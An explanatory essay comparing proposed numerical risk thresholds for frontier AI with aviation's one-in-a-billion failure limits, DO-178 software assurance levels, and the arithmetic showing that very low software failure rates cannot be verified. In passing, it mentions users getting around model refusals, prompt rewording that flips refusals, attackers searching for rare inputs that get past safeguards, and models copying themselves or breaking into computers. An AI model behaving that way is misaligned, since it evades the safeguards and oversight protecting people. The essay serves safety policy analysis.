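# Numerical risk thresholds for frontier AI and the precedent of aviation software

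## How aviation uses failure probabilities and how it treats software

Aviation regulators limit how probable the failure of an aircraft system may be. For a failure that would destroy the aircraft, the usual limit is one chance in a billion per flight hour. Some researchers and legislators want regulation of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, to set a similar limit on the probability of a catastrophe. However, aviation regulators do not require a failure probability for software, because nobody could verify one low enough. Instead, they assign the software a level of development rigour. AI models are also software, though of an unusual kind, so it is an open question whether numerical limits for AI would repeat an approach that software engineers gave up. It is also unclear whether the ability-based limits that AI developers have set for themselves are the closer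 counterpart of aviation's levels, and what to expect from each approach, given the aviation record.

A risk threshold is a stated limit on the probability of a harm of a given severity. For example, a law might forbid the release of any model with more than one chance in a million per year of causing a thousand deaths. A capability threshold is a level of AI ability that, once reached, triggers specified safeguards or a halt. For example, a developer might promise to hold back a model that can guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon until strong protections against misuse are in place. Developers publish such promises in frontier safety frameworks, which are policies that link capability thresholds to evaluations and safeguards. Applying a risk threshold requires estimating a probability, while applying a capability threshold requires finding out what the model can do.

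### Where one in a billion comes from

An appendix to *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular (AC 25.1309-1B) from the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), gives the history of the figure used in aviation. The circular describes one acceptable way for a manufacturer to show that the systems of a large passenger aircraft are safe enough. It is guidance, and the binding rule is section 25.1309 of the federal airworthiness standards.

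The reasoning began in Britain in the 1960s, with the certification of Concorde. The British Civil Aviation Authority estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours, and that roughly a tenth of them came from hazards in the design of aircraft systems. The new aircraft's systems together should therefore cause a severe accident less than once in ten million hours.

That total was hard to check. Analysing every hazard to show that the sum stayed under the limit proved, in the FAA's words, "an onerous and somewhat impractical task". So the British authority assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred ways for its systems to fail catastrophically, and gave each an equal share of the total:

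10⁻⁶ (severe accidents per hour) × 1/10 (share due to systems) ÷ 100 (failure conditions) = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The figure of one hundred was a working assumption that nobody had checked by counting. The result went into the British Civil Airworthiness Requirements, and the FAA adopted the approach in its first circular on the subject in 1982. The values have not changed since.

Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, reaches the same figure another way. A hundred aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulate about ten million hours. Suppose each aircraft has ten systems, and each system has ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions. For the fleet to get through its whole life without such a failure, each of the hundred conditions can have a probability of no more than about 10⁻⁹ per hour. Rushby adds that recent aircraft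 types are built in the thousands, fly more hours and last longer. Three thousand aircraft flying the hours in the example would accumulate about 300 million hours, and a hundred failure conditions all exactly at the limit would then produce about thirty catastrophes. Real designs are not at the limit for every condition, and newer types have a better safety record than older ones. Still, the figure is better understood as a convention that has served well than as a derived optimum. The FAA says it keeps the figure because the safety achieved in service, using it together with the rest of the method, remains acceptable.

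### Severity classes and the single-failure rule

Regulators sort failure conditions, meaning the effects of a failure on the aircraft and its occupants, into five classes by severity, and allow lower probabilities for more severe classes. The limit of one in a billion applies only to the most severe class. The FAA uses this scale:

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Permitted likelihood in words | Average probability per flight hour |
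|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No requirement | No requirement |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | Probable | 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁵ |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | Remote | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁷ |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, or serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | Extremely remote | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ |
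| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 10⁻⁹ or less |

The average probability per flight hour is the number of times engineers predict the condition will occur over the life of all aircraft of the type, divided by the total hours those aircraft will fly. Each boundary is "on the order of" the stated value, and for the two most severe classes the FAA will accept a result up to three times higher. The terms also have meanings beyond the numbers. "Extremely improbable" describes a condition that nobody expects to occur even once in the operating life of all aircraft of the type.

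Designers must assume that any single component may fail on any flight, however unlikely that is, and must show that the aircraft would survive. This rule predates the one-in-a-billion figure. The Concorde standard set no probability for individual catastrophic failure conditions because no single failure was supposed to cause one. If a manufacturer cannot show that several failures are independent, such as the loss of two pumps that share a power supply, the FAA treats them as a single failure. The FAA allows an exception where any knowledgeable, experienced person would conclude that a failure simply would not happen, but it forbids using probability to reach that conclusion.

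The 2024 rules go further in the same direction. When two failures together would be catastrophic and one of them could stay hidden for more than one flight, the manufacturer must first try to design the combination out. If it cannot, the chance that the hidden fault is present may not exceed one in a thousand, and the failures that would then cause the catastrophe may not occur more often than about 10⁻⁵ per hour. In one of the FAA's worked cases, a design does not pass even though the pair of failures has a combined probability of only 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. Once the hidden fault is present, the aircraft depends on a part that fails at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is above the limit.

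### Limits that the FAA places on its own numbers

The FAA provides these figures solely for judging "statistically controllable" contributors to a hazard, not as goals for accident rates or as the rates it expects to see. A calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience indicates that the failure condition can in fact occur. Data on how often components fail are seldom precise enough for accurate estimates, so the FAA wants manufacturers to justify their assumptions and err on the side of caution. The calculation supplements engineering judgment. For very simple and conventional equipment, judgment and a good service record may be enough on their own.

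Software is the largest exception to aviation's numerical method, but not the only one. The FAA does not consider it feasible to quantify how often a crew will make a mistake, so analysts instead ask whether pilots would recognise the problem and could deal with it without excessive workload. If not, the manufacturer changes the design or the task. Emergency lighting and certain escape equipment are also exempt from the probability requirements, because evacuations vary too much to work out how likely each kind is. For this equipment, the FAA prescribes design features or particular reliability tests.

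### Broken parts and design errors

The exception for software rests on the FAA's distinction between failures and errors. A failure is an occurrence after which a component no longer works as intended. An error is a mistake, for example in the requirements, the design or its implementation. Errors may cause failures, but the FAA does not count them as failures.

Butler and Finelli explain in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that hardware fails physically when it wears out, breaks or is affected by something in its surroundings, such as an electromagnetic field. Which hydraulic pump will wear out next is a matter of chance, but a manufacturer that has observed thousands of them can state a failure rate. Software does not fail physically. If a program mishandles a particular combination of speed and altitude, the mistake is in every copy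 from the first day and does not get worse with age.

Software can have a meaningful failure rate. A flawed program gives a wrong answer whenever an input reaches the flaw, and because the inputs keep changing, the wrong answers appear random. Their rate depends on the operational profile, which is the mix of inputs and conditions that the system meets in real use. When the rate has to be very low, it is hard to determine because testing would take impossibly long.

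For hardware, engineers get around the same difficulty by using duplicates. If computers are in separate cases with separate power supplies, electrically isolated and shielded, it is reasonable to assume that they fail independently. Engineers can then multiply their failure probabilities, and the probability that several ordinary parts all fail is very small. Copies of one program share every mistake in it, so their failure probabilities can't be multiplied this way. Having separate teams write separate versions helps to an unknown degree, because programmers tend to make the same kinds of mistakes, as Johnson and Butler (1991) observe in *Design for Validation*. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools for such software, states in its *Introduction to DO-178C* that the industry has no agreed way to calculate a failure rate for design errors.

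Engineers often call failures caused by design errors "systematic" and failures caused by breakage "random". Hardware can fail in both ways, since a complex chip may contain a logical mistake just as a program may. DASA, Australia's defence aviation safety regulator, applies the same grading to complex electronic hardware as to software.

### How software came to have levels

Aviation's software standard is DO-178. The US standards organisation RTCA publishes it, and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, issues the same text as ED-12. The first version came out in 1982, the same year the FAA issued its first circular with numerical probabilities. The circular sorted aircraft functions by consequence into critical, essential and non-essential, and DO-178 sorted software the same way, with the same labels. In 1985, version A replaced these labels with Levels 1, 2 and 3.

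In 1991, NASA engineers Johnson and Butler criticized version A, describing certification under it as more an examination of how a company had developed a system than a verification of the system itself. By then, the Airbus A320 had made passenger aircraft dependent on digital flight controls. Brian Perry, head of avionics and electrical systems at the British Civil Aviation Authority, conceded that the authority could not fully verify that the A320's software had no errors. "It's not satisfactory, but it's a fact of life," he said.

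Version B, published in December 1992, was a complete rewrite that introduced the present grades from A to E (Holloway and Graydon, 2018, *Explicate ’78*). Version C, finished in 2011, updated B, correcting errors and inconsistencies, with supplements for newer programming techniques. The FAA's circular changed more slowly. A 1988 edition brought the US guidance close to Europe's, but only the Europeans kept "hazardous" as a separate class. The FAA added that class in 2024, and its five severity classes now match the five software grades.

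Older software approvals remain valid. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017), the European regulator's guidance, contains a table for converting them. For example, software approved at the old Level 2 is acceptable where a new installation requires Level B, C or D, but not where it requires Level A.

In its 2024 circular, the FAA comes closest to giving an official reason for this approach when it discusses the limits of testing. It explains that engineers traditionally found design errors by exhaustive tests and direct inspection, and still can for simple systems. For a system that performs complex functions, exhaustive testing may be impossible because nobody can determine all the states the system might enter, or impractical because it would take too many tests. The manufacturer may then use "development assurance", which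 is planned, systematic work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation, with more rigour where a malfunction would have worse consequences. This is a reason for controlling how people develop software. The FAA does not quite say that software errors can have no failure rate, though it suggests this by restricting its figures to statistically controllable contributors. DO-178C leaves some room for estimating a rate. Its list of contents, reproduced in the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), has a heading for software reliability models, the statistical techniques that would yield one. The heading is in a section on alternative methods, separate from the tables of objectives that every applicant works through.

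### What the levels require

A design assurance level (DAL) is a grade from A to E that determines how rigorously a company must develop and check a piece of aircraft software. Safety engineers work out what would happen to the aircraft if a function were lost or worked incorrectly, and they base the level on the worst credible failure condition. The developer must meet all the objectives that the standard lists for that level. The counts below come from Rushby for version B and from Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* for version C.

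| Level | Worst failure condition to which the software could contribute | Objectives in DO-178B | Objectives in DO-178C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 66 | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | 65 | 69 |
| C | Major | 57 | 62 |
| D | Minor | 28 | 26 |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | 0 |

An objective states what the developer must achieve and mostly leaves the method open. Holloway and Graydon recast the whole standard as an explicit argument, which makes the steps between levels easier to see. At Level D, the developer must show that the software requirements properly reflect what the aircraft system needs and that the finished code satisfies them, with adequate planning, version control and quality assurance. At Level C, the developer must also justify what lies between those requirements and the code, namely the software's architecture and its detailed, low-level requirements. Level B relies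 much more on independence, meaning that someone other than an item's developer checks it.

Levels A and B differ by only two objectives in version C, but Rapita counts 33 objectives that require independence at Level A and 21 at Level B. Level A also requires test coverage showing that, where the code makes a decision based on several conditions, each condition can change the outcome by itself. Testers must derive these tests from the requirements, not from the code. Rushby points out that this exposes both code that no requirement accounts for and requirements that are too vague to generate such tests.

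None of the objectives includes a failure rate, which Rushby finds puzzling. Regulators tolerate a catastrophic failure condition at a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour and a hazardous one at 10⁻⁷, but the corresponding software levels differ only in how much evidence of correctness the developer collects. Rushby remarks that little attention has been given to how more evidence of correctness makes software suitable for a job that demands a lower failure rate. Whether the levels make aircraft safer in practice is a separate question that has to be answered from the accident record.

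Other industries did tie the grade to a number. IEC 61508, the international standard for safety systems that depend on programmable electronics, uses safety integrity levels (SILs), each of which pairs a band of failure rates with required development methods. According to *Functional Safety of Software-Based Critical Systems* (Ladkin, 2011), the standard covers more or less everything except avionics and medical equipment, and its new idea in the late 1990s was to quantify risk and reduce it until it was acceptable. The prevailing practice had been to look for everything that could go dangerously wrong and fix it. Because each SIL includes a band of failure rates, a supplier can argue that an operating system has run for enough hours without failure to earn a given SIL. That argument does not apply to a design assurance level, which has no failure rate to meet.

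### One function, two kinds of evidence

Suppose a computer moves an aircraft's elevators, the surfaces that pitch its nose up or down, and the aircraft would crash without the computer. Losing this function is then a catastrophic failure condition, so the manufacturer must show that the loss is extremely improbable and that no single failure can cause it.

Let one computer break down once in 100,000 hours, or 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is the rate that Johnson and Butler assume for a processor in one of their examples. A single computer is ten thousand times too unreliable, and it violates the single-failure rule as well. A pair looks better on paper. But no pair can detect the breakdown of the first computer and switch to the second every time, Johnson and Butler note, so some single failures would still get through. The manufacturer therefore installs three computers and a voter that follows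 the majority. The function now survives any one breakdown and disappears only if two computers fail on the same flight. If the average flight lasts 2.5 hours, each computer has a probability of 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ of failing during it, and there are three possible pairs:

3 × (2.5 × 10⁻⁵)² ≈ 1.9 × 10⁻⁹ per flight

Dividing by 2.5 hours gives 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour, just inside the limit. This result holds only if the computers fail independently and all three were working at take-off. The manufacturer also has to analyse the voter, the sensors and the power supplies, and the total probability of all combinations that could cause the loss has to stay at around 10⁻⁹.

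All three computers run the same program. If it contains a mistake, all three produce the same wrong answer at the same time, and the voter passes it on. The calculation does not account for this. Because failure of the function would be catastrophic, the program is assigned Level A, and the manufacturer gives the regulator a different kind of evidence: requirements, records that trace each requirement to code and tests, test results, and reviews by people who did not write what they reviewed.

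Johnson and Butler also separate calculating the probability of physical failure from establishing that there are no design errors. They wanted engineers to prove the absence of design errors mathematically. DO-178 is less strict, and at every level it accepts a case built from reviews, analyses and tests.

### Where the number remains

Aviation still uses numerical safety targets, although people sometimes cite this history as if it had abandoned them. The FAA reissued the figure of one in a billion in 2024, and a manufacturer must still satisfy it, along with the single-failure rule, for every catastrophic failure condition on the aircraft. The manufacturer uses an assurance level instead of a number only where the calculation would need a failure probability for software.

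Meeting all 71 objectives for Level A software under DO-178C does not establish a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ that an engineer can use for the software. Rapita's summary of DO-178C lists 10⁻⁹ next to Level A in a column headed "failure rate", which a reader could easily take to mean that Level A software fails less than once in a billion hours. The rate applies to the failure condition of the aircraft system.

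The FAA's probabilities and DO-178's categories both date from 1982, so the FAA seems never to have required a failure rate for software and then dropped the requirement. Many software engineers did give up a research programme, begun in the early 1970s, that built statistical models to predict the reliability of programs. Butler and Finelli concluded that no such model could be validated at the failure rates that life-critical systems require.

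Under the FAA's definition, errors as well as failures can cause a failure condition, so the limit of one in a billion covers crashes caused by faulty software. But the calculation used to show compliance counts only hardware failures. The 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ in the example is therefore the probability of losing the elevators assuming the software is correct.

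## The case for numerical risk thresholds in AI regulation

Any developer that releases a frontier model accepts some chance that the model will contribute to a disaster. Supporters of risk thresholds want the acceptable chance stated as a number and set by someone other than the developer.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers already decide how much risk is acceptable, but indirectly, through the safeguards they choose. Outsiders usually can't work out how much risk those safeguards imply. Campos and colleagues want a regulator to set the level through a democratically legitimate process. Until one does, they want developers to publish their own limits, consult the public about them, and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries.

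*Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, a report by Behrens and Özcan from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, examines four of those industries: nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. In all four, public authorities define acceptable risk, companies have to show that they stay within it, and inspectors keep checking. In AI, as of October 2024, companies wrote their own thresholds and chose their own tests, and governments examined models only if the companies let them. The report calls this "an inversion" of normal oversight. Behrens and Özcan don't think experts can calculate the right level of risk, because it depends on how much risk people will accept in return for the technology. British officials, for example, judged nuclear plants against the risks that people already accept in daily life, such as traffic accidents.

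Many experts object to AI companies setting thresholds alone. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts in autumn 2024 to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The statement that AI companies alone should set thresholds had the lowest average, at −1.43. The experts were much less sure whether thresholds should be quantitative, with 32.2% neither agreeing nor disagreeing, the highest share for any statement.

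These two views are compatible, since a public authority could decide what is acceptable without using a probability. Britain's nuclear regulator mostly does this. It requires operators to reduce risk until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth, and it judges each plant individually. Medicines regulators in Denmark and Japan weigh the benefits of each drug against its harms.

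### Comparison with reactors and aircraft

A probability lets people compare AI with dangers that governments already regulate. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has proposed a ceiling for the risk of human extinction. In testimony quoted by PC Gamer, he said the level people would accept as reasonable "would be closer to 1 in 100 million per year". In a population of eight billion, that is equivalent to an average of 80 deaths a year.

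In a press interview, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), Russell argued that if an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown is one in ten million per year, an acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. The heads of AI companies have given much higher figures for the chance that AI will cause catastrophic harm to humanity: 25% from Dario Amodei of Anthropic and 10% from Sundar Pichai of Google. Russell concludes that AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow. That corresponds to a risk of about one in a thousand per year, or roughly a 10% chance spread over a century.

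Russell's starting point is stricter than actual nuclear regulation. According to Behrens and Özcan, US operators must keep the chance of core damage below one in 10,000 per reactor-year, and the chance of a large radioactive release below one in a million. If Russell had started from the core-damage limit and reduced it by the same factor of 10 to 100, his ceiling on extinction risk would have been between one in 100,000 and one in a million per year. The nuclear limits also apply to each reactor separately, while a ceiling on extinction risk has to cover every AI system. A regulator would need to divide it among developers and models, much as the British authority divided its total for Concorde among a hundred assumed failure conditions.

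Campos and colleagues make this kind of mistake about aviation when they describe the FAA's figure as the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, equivalent to one in 114,155 years of flying. The figure applies to each failure condition separately. An aircraft with a hundred catastrophic failure conditions, each at the limit, would suffer a catastrophe about once in 1,142 years of flying.

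Still, the comparison doesn't depend on an exact ceiling, since a risk of one in a thousand per year is a hundred times higher than the loosest ceiling above. The risk estimate is the weaker part of the comparison, because the percentages from company heads are personal guesses.

Russell wants different limits for different harms, as the FAA has for different failure conditions. He suggested in a January 2026 webinar that people might tolerate an AI system impersonating a human once a month, but would want the one-in-100-million ceiling for extinction (summarised in Stellar Moments, *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech*, 2026).

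### Committing before commercial pressure arrives

Russell also thinks developers can't be expected to hold back on their own. In remarks that Fortune (2026) reported, he said the heads of the main AI companies would like to "disarm", but any company that did so alone would lose its position to competitors, and its investors would remove its chief executive. A legal limit would bind all the companies at once.

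Campos and colleagues have a version that a single developer could adopt. They want developers to do most of their risk management before the final training run, when nobody is trying to meet a release date and there is still time to build safeguards. It has three main steps:

1. The developer sets a risk threshold, which Campos and colleagues call a "risk tolerance".
2. Experts describe, step by step, how a model could lead to the harm, and estimate the probability of each step.
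3. From these estimates, the developer works out which safeguards it needs at each level of ability.

The third step produces pairs of indicators. A "key risk indicator" is usually a capability threshold, such as a score on a test of hacking skill. A "key control indicator" measures how well a safeguard works, for example by how often users get around a model's refusals. In a hypothetical example from Campos and colleagues, if a model solves 60% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking problems, the developer must protect the model to a specified security level to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. If the developer can't provide that protection, it must stop development until it can.

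Once a developer has fixed its risk threshold, a more capable model needs better safeguards to stay below it. Campos and colleagues fear that without a threshold, risk could keep rising as models improve, while each developer continues to consider whatever safeguards it has adequate.

However, this only works if the estimates in the second step are sound. A company that wants to release a model can lower its estimates instead of improving its safeguards. The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues strongly agreed that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set, and many worried that companies would downplay risks to stay below them. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that current methods can't rigorously show that a given set of safeguards keeps risk under the limit. A developer can also commit in advance to a capability threshold and a specific safeguard, without estimating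 any probability.

### Words that nobody can check

In December 2023, before proposing his ceiling, Russell told the US Senate that developers should have to show regulators that their systems are safe, as makers of aircraft and medicines do. But in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), he called "safe" too general and ill-defined to serve as a requirement. He asked instead for proof that a system would not do certain clearly unacceptable things, such as copying itself or breaking into other computers. In a Handelsblatt interview, *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026), he said that "safe" is fairly easy to define for an aircraft but hard to define for AI.

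Developers' own frameworks have used thresholds that are open to interpretation. Behrens and Özcan compared how Anthropic and OpenAI treated help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in October 2024. Anthropic promised to halt development and deployment if a model could "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific background. OpenAI's threshold was "meaningfully improved assistance" to people with basic training, and it would then halt only deployment. Anthropic explained its terms further in footnotes, but an evaluator who finds that a model makes work on these weapons somewhat easier still has to decide whether the help is significant or meaningful, and two evaluators might well disagree.

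*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) makes the same complaint about laws. The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to keep risk acceptable, but it doesn't quantify acceptable risk or provide a way to measure it. Levy and Perl argue that passing a standard test is weak evidence, because small changes in wording can make leading language models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5 to 20% of the time. If the law stated a failure rate, a second tester could repeat the measurement and overturn the first result.

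This is a good argument for thresholds that outsiders can check, which was the most popular idea in the survey by Schuett and colleagues, with an average of 1.56. It is a weaker argument for probabilities in particular. In the Cybench example, an outsider could rerun the hacking tasks and inspect the security measures, but there is no test to rerun for the 1% chance of $500 million in damage.

### Levy and Perl's test

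Levy and Perl, of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, have tried to supply such a test. In the first stage, a public authority sets an acceptable failure probability, δ, and an operating domain, ε, the range of input variation the system must handle. They compare choosing δ to setting a speed limit, where society accepts some accidents in exchange for mobility and engineers can't determine how many are acceptable. In the second stage, the developer uses two existing statistical tools, RoMA and gRoMA, to put an upper bound on the failure rate. The tester needs access only to the system's inputs and outputs.

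The example in the paper is a car that brakes automatically when its camera sees a pedestrian. The test goes as follows:

1. Take one image that the network correctly classifies as containing a pedestrian.
2. Make many randomly altered copies, for example with glare or sensor noise, all within the limits set by ε.
3. Run each copy through the network and record its confidence in the strongest wrong answer.
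4. Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they don't, rescale them with a standard formula (a Box-Cox transformation) and check again.
5. Count how many standard deviations separate the average score from the score at which the network would give the wrong answer. The normal curve then gives the probability that a random alteration causes an error.
6. Repeat this for a random sample of correctly classified images, average the probabilities, and add a margin of error using Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true one.

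The system passes if the result is no higher than δ. RoMA covers the first five steps and gRoMA the last.

The fifth step allows the test to produce very small numbers. Suppose that a thousand altered copies give wrong-answer scores that average 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and that the network makes an error when the score passes 0.50. That threshold is six standard deviations above the average, and a normal curve has about one billionth of its area beyond that point. So the test gives a probability of one in a billion, although none of the thousand copies came close to causing an error. The number comes almost entirely from the assumption that the scores are normally distributed. A thousand scores can show that the middle of the distribution looks normal, but they provide almost no evidence about one-in-a-billion events.

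Levy and Perl cite checks of RoMA against exact calculations. On aircraft collision-avoidance networks of about 300 neurons, its estimates were within 1% of the true values and took less than 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. For language models given text with random typing errors, the scores often failed the normality test even after rescaling, but the estimates were still close. One estimate, for example, was 94.44% when the true figure was 94.61%. That error of 0.17 percentage points is small enough for many purposes, but it is more than a million times larger than one in a billion.

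Levy and Perl acknowledge that the formal guarantee no longer holds when the scores aren't normally distributed. They suggest choosing a different operating domain where the scores are, such as replacing words with similar ones instead of introducing typing errors. But real users make typing errors, and a certificate that leaves out those errors doesn't show how the model will handle them. The other option, checking every possible input, is impractical for networks of more than a few thousand neurons.

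Hoeffding's inequality creates a further difficulty. It doesn't require the probabilities from different images to be normally distributed, but it needs an enormous sample when the limit is very low. For the braking system, Levy and Perl adopt aviation's figure of 10⁻⁹ per hour. They point out that developers can calculate the required sample size in advance, but don't do so themselves. To get the margin of error down to 10⁻⁹ with 99% confidence, the calculation is:

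ln(100) ÷ (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images

At a million images a second, this would take about 73,000 years, and each image needs its own set of altered copies. Even then the result would be a probability per altered image, while the limit is per hour of driving. Converting one to the other requires knowing how many images the camera takes and how many errors in a row would stop the car from braking.

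The test also leaves out some failures. It starts only from images that the network classifies correctly, so it doesn't count a pedestrian whom the network misses in an unaltered image. It doesn't cover situations outside the operating domain. It also deliberately excludes malicious attacks, because RoMA treats failures as random, as aviation treats the breakdown of a part. That may be reasonable for a braking camera, but many of the catastrophes that people fear from frontier AI involve somebody who is trying to misuse a model and will keep looking for a rare input that works. If one request in a billion gets past a model's safeguards, random users may never find it, but an attacker who does can use it repeatedly.

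Levy and Perl list the governance of general-purpose models among the open problems. They present the braking system as a proof of concept and give no measured results.

### The claim about flight control software

Levy and Perl cite aviation to show that their approach is realistic. They write that aviation guidelines require a critical function such as flight control to have a failure probability of no more than 10⁻⁹ per hour. They say this proves that "verifiable, quantitative safety thresholds are structurally possible" for highly complex systems, and they present it as a model for certifying software.

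The figure is right, but it applies to the failure condition of the aircraft system, and engineers show compliance with a calculation that counts only hardware failures. So flight control is a complex system with a numerical limit, but nobody has verified that its software meets one.

Levy and Perl explain that certification under DO-178C relies on inspecting the software's structure, through source code review, analysis of how the program runs, and formal proofs. They leave out the tests that DO-178C also requires, but they are right that the evidence concerns how the software is built. They propose their sampling test as a replacement because neural networks can't be inspected in this way. The test would therefore depart from aviation's practice for software, so aviation's safety record can't be used as evidence that it works.

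Levy and Perl mention IEC 61508, an industrial standard, when they explain why the authority should choose δ before anyone designs the system. The standard's safety integrity levels include bands of failure rates, but these are targets for the safety function that the whole system performs. It deals with software mainly by requiring particular development techniques at each level, so it may not be a better precedent than aviation software.

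### What remains of the case

The arguments about who should decide and about committing early don't depend on how aviation certifies software. The comparison with other industries is also still partly valid, because the FAA limits the probability of a catastrophe even though it can't put a number on the software's contribution. Russell's ceiling and the risk threshold of Campos and colleagues likewise limit the harm rather than the model's failure rate.

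The FAA's numerical limit is useful in practice because much of the danger in an aircraft comes from parts whose failure rates engineers know. Where engineers don't have such rates, as with software and crew mistakes, the FAA uses other methods. The danger from a frontier model comes mostly from what the model does and what people do with it. If regulators copied the FAA's method exactly, they would leave nearly all of that danger out of the calculation.

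Numerical thresholds are more practical for failures mild enough to tolerate fairly often. To show with 99% confidence that a system fails less than once in a thousand times, a tester needs about 4,600 independent trials without a failure, provided the trials resemble real use. A regulator could enforce a limit like that for a narrow system, or perhaps for a failure like Russell's example of impersonating a human. A limit of one in a billion would require about 4.6 billion trials. So the limits that matter most to supporters of numerical thresholds are also the hardest to check. Russell would impose them anyway, and keep a system off the market if its developer couldn't show that it complied.

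## The objection that such numbers cannot be verified, as software engineers found

A limit on failures can be enforced only if someone can check whether a system meets it. In the early 1990s, software engineers worked out how much testing this would take at the failure rates required in aviation, and concluded that nobody could do it. Their argument is mostly arithmetic and depends little on what the software does.

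### How long a test would take

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, published a well-known version in 1993. They treat a program as a box that takes inputs and gives right or wrong answers. If each input has a probability p of producing a wrong answer, the probability of at least one wrong answer in n inputs is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−np)

A flight control program takes ten or more inputs a second, so its failures follow the same pattern as those of a part with a constant failure rate. Engineers can therefore test it like a part, by running copies under realistic conditions and waiting for one to fail.

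Suppose the program may have no more than one chance in a billion of failing during a ten-hour mission. If it only just meets this requirement, its average time to failure is:

10 hours ÷ 10⁻⁹ = 10¹⁰ hours ≈ 1.14 million years

A test of one unit would have to run for about 1.14 million years, on average, to produce a single failure. Ten units would need about 114,000 years, and 10,000 units would need 114 years. Butler and Finelli note that these systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten. Relying on a single failure would also leave a large chance of passing a bad system or rejecting a good one, so a proper test would take even longer.

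This requirement is ten times stricter than the FAA's because its limit of one in a billion applies to ten hours rather than one. Under the FAA's limit, a single unit would need 114,000 years and 10,000 units would need about 11 years.

### Extrapolating from repairs

Programs usually improve as testers find and fix mistakes. A reliability growth model fits a curve to this improvement and extends it, so that engineers can estimate the failure rate of the latest version without a long test.

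Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan. One of the programs, A1, failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on 0.077% after the sixth. Each repair cut the failure rate by about three quarters on average. A ten-hour mission at ten inputs a second has 360,000 inputs, so the program's failure rate per input can be at most about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. If the trend continued, A1 would reach that rate after 23 repairs.

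But testers can fix the 23rd bug only after they see it cause a failure. That would happen about once in 10¹⁴ inputs, or about once in 340,000 years at ten inputs a second. For the other five programs in the experiment, the wait for the last bug would range from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These figures also assume that a trend based on six repairs continues while the failure rate falls by another eleven orders of magnitude.

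Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, found the same diminishing returns in a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, total testing time rose almost twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Testers tend to first find the faults that cause frequent failures, and the remaining ones are harder to find and less worth fixing. In a study of large IBM programs by Edward Adams, about a third of the faults were so rare that each would cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation. A fault like that hardly matters in most software, but in a flight control system it would cause about 2 × 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, more than twenty times the limit for a catastrophic failure condition.

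Repairs can also introduce new mistakes, and the earlier trend doesn't show how serious the newest one might be. Littlewood's conservative solution is to treat a repaired program as new and count only the testing done since the last repair.

### Voting among separate versions

Another idea was to have several teams write the same program and let a voter follow the majority. Butler and Finelli show why this was attractive. Suppose that each of three versions fails once in a million executions, a rate that testers could confirm in weeks. If the versions fail independently, the probability that at least two fail together is:

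3 × (10⁻⁶)² = 3 × 10⁻¹² per execution

At one execution a second, that is about one failure in 100 million hours. If they don't fail independently, the probability of failure in an hour could be anything from zero to about 1%.

Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs each. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Shared habits among programmers are one reason, but Littlewood gives another that would apply even if the teams had nothing in common. Some inputs are harder to handle than others, so if one version fails on an input, that input is probably hard and the other versions are more likely to fail on it too.

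Engineers could try to measure how often versions fail together. But the system can't be more reliable than its worst pair of versions, so showing that it almost never fails requires showing that every pair almost never fails together, which takes as much testing as before. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, two versions fail together once in ten million hours. A hundred-year test would probably not reveal this, and engineers who then assumed independence would overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of more than 300.

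### The rule for failure-free testing

Testers don't have to wait for a failure. A long enough run without one is also evidence, and there is a simple rule for how long it has to be. If the true failure probability is p, the chance of n successes in a row is about e^(−np). When np is 3, that chance is 5%. So if a system completes n trials without failing, a tester can be 95% confident that its failure probability is below 3/n. Turned around, the rule is:

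failure-free trials needed ≈ 3 ÷ target failure probability

For 99% confidence, 4.6 replaces the 3. The rule also applies to hours of operation, so demonstrating a limit of one failure in a billion hours requires three billion hours without a failure. The three thousand aircraft in Rushby's example would accumulate only a tenth of that, and their full service record would be available only after they had retired.

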